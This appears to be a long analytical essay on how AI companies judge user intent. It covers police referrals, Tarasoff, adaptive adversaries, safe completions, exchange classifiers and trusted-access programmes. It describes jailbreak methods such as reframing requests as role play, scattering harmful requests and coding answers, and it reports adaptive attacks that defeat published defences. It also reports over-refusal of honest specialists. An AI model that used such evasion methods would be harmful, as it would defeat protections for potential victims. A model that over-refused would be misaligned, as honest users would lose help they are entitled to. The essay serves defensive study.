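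Michael German, the former FBI agent who expects many false alarms, also objects that police sometimes respond badly to reports, so a referral can put someone's privacy at risk without making anybody safer. OpenAI has also cited the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause a family. German still thinks AI companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm. Liability would give them a reason to change how their chatbots answer, which they could do without reading more private conversations or sending more names to the police.

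People who favour a legal duty to report often invoke *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student at Berkeley told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist who recognises, or by professional standards should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking another step, depending on the case.

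By analogy, a company that reads a user's plan to kill a particular woman should disclose it. The argument is strongest in a case like Zhou's, where he described a specific person and the police could find her. It is weaker for Tumbler Ridge, where nobody has shown that the flagged messages identified a victim. A therapist also has professional training and has usually met the patient, perhaps many times, while an AI company's reviewer knows the user only through an account. A duty based on what a competent professional should have recognised is hard to apply when no profession has established how to recognise a killer from chat logs.

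The facts of *Tarasoff* also give little reason to rely on police referrals. The psychologist told the police, who spoke to the man and released him. A warning to Tarasoff or a more thorough inquiry might have saved her. Zhou's former girlfriend benefited from something close to both, because the deputies came to check on her and asked what she knew.

One of the dissenting judges, William Clark, warned that patients would stop confiding in therapists if they expected to be reported, and that violence might increase because fewer patients would get treatment. Similarly, if people with violent thoughts learn that an employee may read what they type to a chatbot, some may write less, and the company would lose the leakage that made referrals possible. But silence may do less harm with a chatbot than with a therapist if the conversations were making the person worse. No one has measured which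 effect is larger.

### The prosecutors' appeal

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other AI companies. According to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026), 21 prosecutors signed the letters, including all five of New York City's district attorneys. They complained that many AI platforms fail to flag or end conversations with clear warning signs, or to alert the police to significant risks. They asked companies to have people review high-risk conversations about firearms and to refer serious threats to the police or to mental health crisis teams. They also asked each company to publish its firearm policies in one place and audit them.

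The option of a crisis team improves on a simple demand for more police reports. Many of the people in these cases were suicidal or in distress, and a clinician may be better than an armed officer at finding out what someone meant. The letters also note that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police when a user indicates a plan to hurt others. OpenAI says it notifies police in the most serious cases, but it sets the criteria itself and can change them, as it did after Tumbler Ridge.

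The prosecutors also want a chatbot to enter a "crisis protocol" if a user shows an interest in firearms along with violent or suicidal intent. The user could not undo the protocol by reframing the conversation or calling it role play, which are also ways to disguise a jailbreak. This follows the reasoning of threat assessment, since a man who has said he wants to shoot his colleagues does not become harmless by saying he is writing a screenplay. But the protocol would also stay on for a real screenwriter who typed the villain's speech before explaining the film, because the chatbot would have to ignore the explanation even though it was true.

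## How do adversaries adapt once they know the criteria?

The Secret Service published its criteria in 1998, so anyone planning to attack a governor can find out what investigators look for. He can easily remove some of the warning signs by no longer reading about assassins, keeping no diary and telling nobody what he intends. But to attack, he still has to find out where the governor will be, get a weapon, travel there and get past security, even if he hides these steps or invents an innocent reason for them.

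Fein and Vossekuil knew that some potential assassins maintain "outward appearances of normality" while they think about an attack, but all 83 people in their study acted before the guide came out. Two-thirds had revealed that they were considering an attack, but people who know that investigators talk to friends and relatives may reveal less.

### Usman Khan's year of good behaviour

A dangerous person can also pretend to have changed. *Inquests Arising from the Deaths in the Fishmongers' Hall Terror Attack* (2021), a report by the judge who acted as coroner, describes a man who seemed to comply with close supervision for almost a year and then killed two people.

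Police arrested Usman Khan in 2010, when he was 19, and he later admitted trying to set up a militant training camp in Kashmir. Intelligence reports from his years in prison consistently described him as a leading extremist who bullied and radicalised other inmates. In April 2018 a prison psychologist found a high risk that he would return to extremist activity after his release. Shortly before he left prison that December, the authorities received intelligence that he intended to carry out an attack.

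After his release, Khan wore a GPS tag, met his probation officer regularly, stayed away from old associates and applied for jobs. MI5 and the police monitored him and found no significant suspicious activity. On 29 November 2019 he went to an event at Fishmongers' Hall in London organised by Learning Together, a Cambridge University programme that taught students and prisoners side by side. He stabbed Saskia Jones and Jack Merritt to death and injured others before armed police shot him dead.

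Khan had to prepare for the attack, but he could keep the preparation short. He began buying clothing and parts for a fake suicide vest on 20 November. He bought most of what he needed the day before the attack, probably including the kitchen knives he used. The police and MI5 knew nothing about these purchases.

Khan's lies were easier to discover. He told probation officers that he had only wanted to set up a mosque or a religious school, which contradicted his own guilty plea. He also claimed to have challenged extremists in prison, when he had been a leading one himself. An investigator who compared his story with his actions could have found both contradictions in official records. Yet his probation officer gave them very little weight, and a specialist counter-terrorism probation officer suggested at the inquest that they were unimportant. A new risk assessment, almost finished when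 Khan attacked, proposed a marked reduction in his risk rating. The jury found that his "poster boy" image had created a blind spot.

Khan didn't defeat this criterion, because the people supervising him hardly used it. His lies alone would not have predicted an attack, since a released prisoner may lie about his crimes out of shame. But they were a good reason to doubt what he said about himself.

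The prison authorities already had a term for this danger, "deceptive compliance". The psychologist who had assessed Khan distinguished between an absence of bad behaviour and evidence of good behaviour. A man can obey a curfew for months and then carry out an attack. Real progress is harder to fake because other people can usually see signs of it. Khan's probation officer thought Learning Together was a very good influence on him, but didn't know that Khan was doing no actual work with the programme, something its staff could have told the officer.

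We can't be sure that Khan was pretending all along. His mentoring ended abruptly in the autumn of 2019, he couldn't find work and he became more isolated, so he may have given up on an ordinary life only then. Either way, his record of obeying the rules was a poor guide to what he would do next.

Even that record was partly false. Tests after his death showed that he had recently used cocaine, which his supervisors had missed. According to the coroner, detecting the drug use would have given the authorities grounds to return him to prison. Khan could prepare a story for a meeting with his probation officer, but it would not have changed the result of a random drug test.

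### Trial runs at the airport

*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) demonstrated a more general advantage of random checks by studying CAPS, a computer system that American airports had used since 1999 to select passengers for extra screening. CAPS scored passengers' records against a secret profile based on past terrorists and flagged those with the highest scores. It also flagged a few people at random.

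Passengers could tell when the system had flagged them, because staff searched their bags or questioned them. Even without knowing what was in the profile, a terrorist group could therefore send its members on harmless flights, see who got through without extra screening, and choose one of those members for the attack.

Suppose an airport has enough staff to search 8% of passengers thoroughly. Chakrabarti and Strauss assume, for illustration, that a thorough search catches an armed terrorist 75% of the time and the ordinary check catches him 25% of the time. If the airport chooses all 8% at random, its chance of catching him is:

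0.08 × 0.75 + 0.92 × 0.25 = 29%

Now suppose it chooses 2% at random and 6% by profile. If c is the chance that the profile flags this particular terrorist, the airport's chance of catching him is:

0.02 × 0.75 + c × 0.75 + (0.98 − c) × 0.25 = 26% + c/2

Suppose the profile would flag eight of the ten people in a group. If the group picks an attacker without any trial flights, the profile has an 80% chance of flagging him, and the airport catches him 66% of the time. If trial flights show which two people the profile misses, the group can send one of them. The airport then catches him only 26% of the time, which is worse than if it had selected passengers at random. Profiling is better than random selection only when the chance of flagging the attacker is above 6%.

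Trial flights don't help against random selection, because someone who has passed through four times without a search is as likely as anyone else to be searched the fifth time.

A passenger's chance of being flagged by CAPS also depended on who else was on the flight, so one trial flight could not show whether that passenger would be flagged on a later one. Chakrabarti and Strauss simulated 7,000 attacks for each combination of assumptions about scores and number of trial flights. Profiling became worse than random selection once the attackers required four trial flights without a flag, and useless once they required six. The researchers had to guess how scores were distributed because the government kept that secret.

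Profiling ended up only three percentage points worse than random selection against a group that ran trials, and it was far better against a group that ran none. When the group did run trials, improving the ordinary check mattered more than the choice between profiling and random selection. If that check caught 40% of terrorists instead of 25%, the airport using random selection would catch about 43% overall.

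### What it costs to fake a feature

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, developed a more general theory of how people respond to a known rule. They describe a game with two players. One publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the other may then change his features in order to be accepted. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so moving from rejection to acceptance gains him 2. If c(x, y) is the cost of changing his features from x to y, and y would be accepted, he will make the change when:

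c(x, y) < 2

Their example is a school that admits pupils partly on the number of books at home, which correlates with success at school. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the school wants families who own at least 100 books, that admission is worth 2 to a family, and that each extra book costs 0.04. A family will buy up to 49 books to get in, because a fiftieth would bring the total cost to 2, as much as admission is worth. The school can therefore require 149 books. A family with 100 will buy 49 more, but a family with 99 would need 50 and won't think it worthwhile.

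This rule admits the right families, but it makes some of them buy books they don't need. If books were free, every family could meet any requirement and the rule would be useless.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. It did better than a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only a little, although the estimate of how hard it was for spammers to change their features was only roughly correct. In a later experiment based on theirs, *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) found that an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 81% to about 54% once people could change their features, compared with 50% for guessing. A classifier that correctly anticipated the changes was about 80% accurate. Both studies had to model how people would respond, and a real adversary may find an easier way to change his features than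 the designer expected.

Faking a feature can cost an adversary more than money or effort. A spammer could make his message look innocent by removing the link to malicious software, but then the message would no longer do what he wanted. Let V be what the adversary gains if he gets through and keeps everything he wanted, k the cost of the disguise, and L the part of V that the disguise makes him give up. The disguise is worthwhile when:

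k + L < V

A criterion is therefore likely to remain useful if faking it is difficult or defeats the adversary's purpose. It also has to be easy for honest people to meet, or it will exclude them too. The steps of an attack remain useful criteria because an assassin who gives up his weapon, or never goes near his target, gives up the attack. Obeying a curfew did not remain useful, because Khan could do it easily and still be able to attack.

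### Why prompts are easier to change

A stated purpose is easy to fake, and faking it doesn't hinder the attacker. The thief can say in one sentence that he is testing his company's security, and the resulting email is just as useful to him. A more detailed story takes a little longer, and he can get a language model to write it.

His follow-up requests are harder to fake, because if he doesn't ask for a version of the email for the bank's customers, he gives up something he wanted. But he can include the bank in his original story or ask for that version from another account, which weakens this criterion too.

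The model could add a line identifying the email as a training exercise, to make it useless to a thief. A real tester might accept the line if it appeared only after an employee had clicked, but a thief could delete it before sending the email. A chatbot's user can edit what he receives, whereas a spammer has to keep the malicious link in the message he sends.

Quick feedback makes adaptation even easier. The terrorist group had to make its trial flights harmless, because an attacker caught with a weapon would go to prison. A thief can test his real request, since a refusal may delay him by only a few seconds. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 100 attempts would give him an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and some requests may fail however often he tries, but he can also learn from each refusal.

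Reframed requests have evaded safeguards designed to infer intent, including Intention Analysis. OpenAI has also found that malicious actors spread their work across several AI models, so one company may see only part of it.

### Tests against attackers who adapt

A defence can look much stronger than it is if researchers test it only on old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The researchers used automated methods and held a contest with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks in every scenario they tried.

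The 12 defences included Circuit Breaker, one of the defences compared with SENTINEL in its tests. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model reads for another user. The study gives good reason to doubt any defence tested only on a fixed set of prompts, though it was not specifically about intent inference.

Nasr and colleagues assumed that attackers had plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how difficult that would be. An ordinary attacker has fewer resources but may be able to copy a jailbreak that somebody else has found. The researchers also tested each defence in isolation, but an AI company can combine several and close the accounts of repeat attackers.

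The main tests of intent inference were easier. Zhang and colleagues tested Intention Analysis on ready-made jailbreaks and existing automated attacks. For one of the automated attacks, they created the odd strings of characters on two Vicuna models and reused them on others. This tests whether an attack transfers between models, but not what an attacker could do after studying Intention Analysis.

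Farzam and colleagues tested FrameShield on fixed collections of prompts, including a set of jailbreaks from earlier research. FrameShield looks for unusual framing, so an attacker who knows about it has a reason to write more plainly. It would still make attacks harder if plain framings work less well as jailbreaks. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often prompts both escape detection and obtain harmful help.

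TurnGate, the monitor for long conversations, had a harder test because the automated attacker could react to refusals and try again. Repeated attempts let the attacker achieve far more of its goals. In the same study, it eventually achieved most of its goals against Intention Analysis, although Zhang and colleagues had reported that attacks on the models they defended succeeded less than 10% of the time on average. The two studies used different models and goals, so we can't attribute the whole difference to adaptation. Still, the lower figures are a poor guide to how well Intention Analysis would work against a persistent attacker.

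Attackers can also adapt over the course of a conversation. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites tests in which human attackers using several messages succeeded more than 70% of the time against defences that had allowed fewer than 10% of single-message attacks. The paper proposes separate checks on a request's intent, context and consistency, followed by a check on the answer. An attacker would have to pass all of them, though one convincing cover story might pass several.

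### Random review and unexpected questions

Like the airport, an AI company could review some conversations at random. If it reviewed 1% of them, someone who had 100 harmful conversations would have a 63% chance of having at least one reviewed. Random review could therefore help against a long campaign, such as the espionage operation that used Claude. But someone who needed only one conversation would have a 99% chance of avoiding review.

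Random review would also expose many private conversations. At ChatGPT's scale, 1% of queries would be about 25 million a day. A company could use software for most of the reviews. Even then, rereading a conversation adds no new evidence, unlike an airport search, which can reveal a weapon. Random selection would be more useful if it led to corroboration, such as a call to the tester's employer.

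Adversaries also must not be able to predict who will be selected. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* describes a warning that passengers might learn whether they would get a full check by reading the bar code on their boarding pass. It suggests selecting passengers by rolling dice at the checkpoint instead.

Questions can be unpredictable too. Chakrabarti and Strauss describe how security staff for El Al, the Israeli airline, ask passengers who paid for their tickets and why they are travelling. If the answers are unsatisfactory, a second officer asks different questions, and staff may separate companions to check that their stories match. A chatbot could also vary its questions, but its users don't have to answer at once, as passengers do. They can take an hour to reply or start again from another account.

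### Giving less away

CAPS was vulnerable because passengers knew when they had been flagged. An AI company could make its refusals less informative, for example by not explaining which part of a request caused the problem. A thief who asked for an email would still know whether he had received it, so the company can't hide the result completely without deceiving him.

*HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence that deceives suspected attackers over several messages. In one demonstration, the system strengthened its defensive response as a user moved from neutral political comment to a more hostile request. Such a system could waste attackers' time and make their trials less reliable. But the researchers constructed the dialogue to become hostile, so it provides little evidence of how often the system would suspect a politics student. A wrongly suspected student may believe a deliberately misleading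 answer, whereas after a refusal they could rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

Vague refusals also harm honest users. The email tester could arrange confirmation from his employer if he knew it was required, but a vague refusal leaves him unsure whether to provide evidence, change his request or give up.

### Making accounts harder to replace

A ban does little to stop a user who can open another account within minutes, and the attacker in Tumbler Ridge had a second account. A company could require a payment, an identity check or a waiting period before it allows riskier requests.

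Suppose a thief expects to make $500 from a phishing email, each attempt to get a model to write it has a 5% chance of success, and the company closes his account after every failure. An attempt is worth $25 to him on average, so he will keep trying if a new account costs $1 but stop if it costs more than $25.

An honest user who loses an account by mistake faces the same burden. The company would need to be fairly sure before closing an account, which is difficult with a detector like SENTINEL that stops many harmless borderline requests. Identity checks also exclude people who have no documents or who want to ask about an abusive partner anonymously. The company could limit these harms by requiring extra checks only for the riskiest kinds of help, though a determined thief might still use somebody else's account.

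### Sharing warnings between companies

Fein and Vossekuil recommend that police forces share information about their cases, because an attacker may consider several targets in different places. In Khan's case, Learning Together's staff did not know that prison authorities regarded him as a dangerous, radicalising figure. The jury concluded that failures to share information and guidance contributed to the deaths.

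AI companies could similarly warn each other about people they had banned for fraud. This would make it harder for a thief to divide his work between companies, but they would need a way to recognise the same person across their services. The warnings would not stop him from running a model on his own computer.

Sharing also makes a false alarm more harmful. An honest tester banned by one company can normally go to another, but with a shared blacklist he might lose access everywhere. If each company treated the others' bans as independent evidence, one company's mistake could look like agreement among several. Companies could reduce this risk by sharing what a user did instead of their verdict on him, though this would disclose more of his private conversations.

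### How much should users know?

Companies could also keep their criteria secret. The CAPS profile was secret, but terrorists could still have used trial flights to learn which of their members it missed. Hardt and colleagues accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary, but call it "not a robust solution" because information may leak and outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. Secrecy can at least force an adversary to run trials, but this slows a jailbreaker much less than a terrorist, since four prompts take a minute or two and four trial flights take days and cost money.

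Secrecy can also hide weaknesses from people who would help to fix them. UC San Diego announced a study in which researchers bought a government-surplus airport scanner on eBay and tested it in a laboratory. The authorities had evaluated the scanner in secret, but it was still vulnerable to attackers who study and adapt. The researchers recommended independent public testing.

Users have a reasonable claim to know the rules as well. They can't be sure of following rules they haven't seen, and if they lose an account without knowing why, they can't easily show that the company was wrong. The prosecutors who wrote to AI companies in December 2026 wanted firearm policies published for a different reason, to hold the companies to account.

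A company can publish its rules without publishing everything about how it enforces them. It could say which uses it forbids, what evidence would support an unusual request and how to appeal, while keeping secret its exact thresholds and which conversations it picks for random review. An outside auditor could check the secret parts. The White House commission that recommended passenger profiling in 1997 proposed a similar arrangement, combining a secret profile with periodic consultation with the Department of Justice to prevent discrimination. Farzam and colleagues likewise described how FrameShield works but did not release their full collection of prompts with the paper.

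Publishing a criterion does the most damage when people can easily fake meeting it. A list of suspicious phrases would lose most of its value once thieves read it, although they could probably discover many of the phrases by trial and error. But a company could safely tell the email tester that it will help once his employer's security department confirms the exercise, because a thief who read that rule would still need somebody there to vouch for him.

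## Is it better to judge the answer than the asker's intent?

If an honest tester and a thief can send the same message, a model might do better to ignore who sent it and consider what its answer would let either of them do. A false job title would then not help the thief. A jailbreaker also needs the model's answer, and the model can leave out the dangerous part without accusing anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved some way in this direction.

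### Safe completions

OpenAI used to train its models to decide from the prompt whether to answer or refuse. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) give an example of how this could go wrong. They sent o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem, but refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious. Someone with harmful intent could exploit such a model by learning which wording sounds innocent.

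Under their alternative, safe completion, the model gives as much help as it can within limits on what the answer may contain. It first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, general guidance, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests something safer. It then practises on many prompts, and training reinforces the replies that score well. The score is:

r = h × s

The score multiplies s, how safe the reply is, by h, how helpful it is, both between 0 and 1. A completely unsafe reply therefore scores zero however helpful it is. A reply can get a high h either by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

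Suppose, with invented numbers, that a finished phishing email for the email tester scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, which multiply to 0.09. A flat refusal scores 1 for safety but 0.1 for helpfulness, which gives 0.1. An explanation of how companies run these exercises might score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, which gives 0.6. Training would then push the model towards the explanation, which is somewhat useful to a tester but would help a thief very little.

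OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime, which determines what counts as safe. The policy used to depend on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing, and now depends on whether the reply would make the wrongdoing materially easier, for example by giving detailed steps or solving a problem the criminal has run into. A model may therefore describe in broad terms how thieves steal cars. Intent still matters in one situation, when a user clearly says he wants to hurt someone. The model should then refuse, even if the information would normally be allowed.

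Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use, with another model grading the replies. They compared GPT-5 Thinking, which OpenAI had trained with safe completions, with o3. GPT-5's share of safe replies was 9 percentage points higher on ambiguous requests and 10 points higher on malicious ones. But GPT-5 was also newer and more capable, so they also compared two versions of one model that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous requests and about as safe on the rest, though slightly less safe on malicious requests about crime.

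Human reviewers then compared the same two versions on 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained reply more helpful 30%. On this evidence, safe-completion training mainly makes a model more helpful without making it less safe.

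Judging the answer may also make the remaining failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe replies as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

On malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale in the fairer comparison. This is one of the larger gains, but it is less impressive than it looks because a flat refusal scores 1 and a reply offering only safety advice scores 2. A model could therefore gain a point just by refusing more informatively. The prompts also came from everyday use, so the results provide little evidence about how well safe completions hold up against someone who studies them and adapts.

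*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats safety as a property of the output, although its own method keeps the model's refusals and is meant to make them more constructive.

### Checking the request and the answer together

A trained model can still write something it shouldn't, so developers add classifiers to stop those replies. Anthropic trained its first Constitutional Classifiers on examples generated from written rules about permitted and forbidden content. These classifiers checked the request and the answer separately. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get around them by scattering a harmful request through harmless material, or by having the model answer in coded language that looked innocent to anyone who hadn't read the request.

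Anthropic's newer system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer alongside the request as the model writes it. To test it, the company invited people to find jailbreaks that extracted answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it obtained reasonably detailed answers to more than five of the eight. Participants found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts against the older pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate is about half that of the older pair, but two cases are too few to be sure of the difference.

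About 198,000 attempts produced one high-risk jailbreak of the version Anthropic built for everyday use, which adds an activation probe. No participant got answers to all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. However, experts outside the competition had completely broken an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

A disguise that gets an attacker past the classifier may also make the model's answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two disguises to a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. However, the gap between the two scores suggests that someone could find a disguise that does less damage.

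The exchange classifier alone needed about 50% more computing than the older pair. Anthropic reduced this to 3.5% of the older pair's computing by using the probe to decide which exchanges needed a full check. *Exstill* (2026), which describes how several AI companies screen their traffic, reports that the system uses roughly 1% as much computing as running the model, down from 23.7% for the first version. It also reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety checks separately from the reply to avoid delays, so the user may get the answer before the check is finished.

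In the month-long trial on real traffic, the new system would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first version. Nearly all queries are presumably harmless, so the false-alarm rate can't be much higher than 0.05%. At ChatGPT's scale of 2.5 billion queries a day, that rate would still mean up to 1.25 million mistaken refusals each day.

A biologist might also get those refusals often, while someone asking for recipes would almost never get one. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked Claude models to screen biological sequences for danger. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 38% of the harmless sequences, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 7% and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. The refusals may have come from the models rather than a classifier, but they show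 that the average refusal rate over all traffic is a poor guide to how often a specialist will be refused.

Anthropic tested its system only on weapons that could kill many people, where few honest users need the forbidden details. The email tester is a harder case because he needs the finished email for honest work, and the classifier would receive the same exchange if the thief had sent the request.

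### One reply for everyone who might send the message

According to Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, a model can think about everyone likely to send a particular message and choose the best reply for the whole group. The model then needs only a rough idea of how many of those people are thieves, and doesn't have to decide whether this user is a tester or a thief.

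The earlier calculation for the email tester allowed only two choices, helping or refusing. With more kinds of reply available, the model should choose the reply a that minimises:

p × H(a) + (1 − p) × C(a)

Here p is the share of senders who are malicious, H(a) is the harm done when one of them gets reply a, and C(a) is the harm to an honest sender who gets it. The unit is the harm of refusing one honest tester. Suppose, as before, that a thief with the finished email does 20 units of harm. Suppose also that general guidance does the tester 0.3 units of harm, because he still has to write the email himself, and helps the thief do 2 units. The table gives the average harm per sender.

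| Share of senders who are thieves | Finished email | General guidance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 1.00 | 0.39 | 0.95 |
| 17% | 3.40 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 10.00 | 1.15 | 0.50 |

With these numbers, the model should write the email when fewer than about 1.6% of senders are thieves, give general guidance up to about 26%, and refuse above that. When the model had only two choices, the right response to the request for a version aimed at the bank's customers, where 17% of senders were thieves, was to refuse, but now it is to give general guidance.

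The same reasoning supports a nearly absolute rule against helping with the worst weapons. If helping one malicious person would do a million times as much harm as refusing an honest person, the model should refuse even if only about one sender in a million is malicious.

Nobody knows these shares very well, and they change in response to the rule. If thieves discover that a certain message reliably gets them a phishing email, more of them will send it, until writing the email is no longer the best reply. The best reply also depends on which product receives the message. A tool sold only to corporate security departments probably has fewer thieves among its users than a free public chatbot, so it could reasonably write the email more often.

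This approach still depends on intent. The model has to estimate how many senders mean harm, and a stated reason can change that estimate if honest people are more likely to give it. All the approach avoids is judging one sender's intent without enough evidence.

### Checking who is asking

A company can also check facts about the user instead of relying on what he says about himself. OpenAI does this for security work through a programme called Daybreak, which has two levels of trusted access, Blue and Red. Under OpenAI's terms in late November 2026, an individual applying for Blue needs a paid plan, a physical security key for signing in and an identity check, and may still be turned down. With Blue access, some models refuse less often on tasks such as analysing malicious software or responding to a break-in.

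Red covers more aggressive work, including penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission). It is available only to approved organisations, not individuals. The newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval.

Approval can make a large difference to how much help an expert gets. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model available under Red, completed 95% of advanced security requests in OpenAI's own evaluation, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol. If real requests are similar to those in the evaluation, an honest expert without access gets help with almost none of their advanced requests.

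An identity check can't establish what someone intends, because a criminal can have a valid passport. It does tell the AI company who to ban and makes it harder for that person to come back under another name. Knowing who a user is also doesn't show that they have permission to test a particular company's systems. OpenAI allows Daybreak users to work only on systems that they own, operate or have explicit authorisation to test, but it makes them responsible for staying within those limits, so it may have only a user's word that the company has agreed to the test.

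An approved user's behaviour therefore still matters. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that GPT-6 Cyber comes with extra account security, more monitoring and more frequent checks with OpenAI when a user requests something high-risk. OpenAI says in *GPT‑6 Cyber* that it trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. An agreed scope gives a detector something definite to compare with the user's behaviour. If someone approved to test one company starts probing another, he contradicts his story much as the email tester did when he mentioned the bank.

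This system also causes problems for honest users. OpenAI says that Daybreak is unavailable in some regions and that approved users may still get refusals when a request seems too ambiguous. The company also removed access from some individual Blue accounts because of its own technical error, and told their owners to reapply with no guarantee of approval. Johnson reports that in late October OpenAI told Blue members with personal accounts that it would use data from their sessions to improve its models, even if they had chosen not to share it. After complaints, the company said that members could still opt out of training and that it would use the data only for safety.

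For the email tester, a phishing exercise probably counts as red teaming, which means simulating an attack to test an organisation's defences. OpenAI puts that under Red, so his employer would have to apply, and a self-employed tester could not get access. But the employer's application would provide someone to vouch for him, which an ordinary chat lacks. With approval, he might get the finished email that a content rule would deny him. He would need the bank's authorisation before asking for the second version, and a bank probably could not authorise anyone to deceive customers through their private email accounts. The thief would have to find a real organisation to sponsor him, or steal both an approved account and the means to sign in to it.

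### When the reason makes no difference

In October 2026 OpenAI stopped taking the user's reason into account for some questions about past mass attacks, writing that its limits "apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking." Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*, reports that ChatGPT will tell everyone less about these attacks and the attackers, even if a web search would turn up the same facts. It won't reconstruct how an attack happened, including the attacker's weapons and where they came from, or closely compare the harm done by different attacks. Users can still ask how attacks affected victims and communities, and how to spot warning signs.

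In April, OpenAI still aimed to allow neutral historical questions about violence, as long as the answers left out operational instructions. ChatGPT will now withhold an account of how a past attacker got his gun, even if it contains no instructions.

There is a reasonable case for the change. Anybody can claim to be a historian, and half the school attackers in the Secret Service's 2019 study had shown an unusual interest in violent topics such as Columbine. A student can usually find the details in a news report or an official inquiry, but so can a potential attacker, which limits what the rule can achieve. Most of the benefit would have to come from making the material slower to collect and compare, and from preventing a chatbot from discussing it at length with someone who admires the killer.

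Judging the answer alone does the most harm to people who study attacks to prevent them. Fein and Vossekuil built their method on detailed reconstructions of 74 incidents. A trainee threat assessor who asks ChatGPT for a similar reconstruction of a mass shooting will get the same limited answer as a teenager planning to copy the shooting.

OpenAI still considers intent in some cases. In the same announcement, it said that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations with users who seem fixated on violence, and that teenagers would no longer get practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing suggests that they are violent. The second rule ignores intent and relies on a static feature, the user's age, which OpenAI estimates from signals such as behaviour. An adult mistaken for a teenager can correct the error by proving his age, which is much easier than proving that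 he means no harm.

### Harmless answers in dangerous hands

All these ways of limiting an answer work best when the dangerous part is separate from the useful part, which it often isn't. In reply to the engineering version of the pyrotechnics question, GPT-5 declined to give any figures and offered a checklist of questions for the manufacturer. A licensed technician preparing a firework display might find the checklist helpful, but he had asked for the figures, which are useful to him for the same reason they are useful to a bomber. With the phishing email there is even less to separate, because the tester needs it to be as convincing as the thief does.

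Judging answers alone also works poorly for information that becomes dangerous only in combination, since each reply in a long conversation may be acceptable on its own. Partly for this reason, OpenAI has brought intent back into safe completions. In its May 2026 post on sensitive conversations, OpenAI described training ChatGPT to recognise potential harmful intent from context, and presented this as building on the safe-completion approach. Something the user said earlier can now lead ChatGPT to refuse a request it would normally answer.

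A content rule does more harm when more honest people need the answer it blocks. Hardly anyone has a good reason to ask a chatbot for a nerve agent recipe, so a model can refuse everyone while inconveniencing few honest people, and inferring intent would mainly give people a chance to fool it. But many companies have a good reason to want a realistic phishing email, and they can be identified and can vouch for their staff, so checking who is asking is worthwhile.

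At the other extreme, some answers are harmless in almost anybody's hands, such as when a student union is busiest. No sensible content rule would block that answer, and a university could hardly vouch for every student who asks for it. When the man accused of the Florida State University shooting asked, the only reason to refuse him was in his earlier messages.
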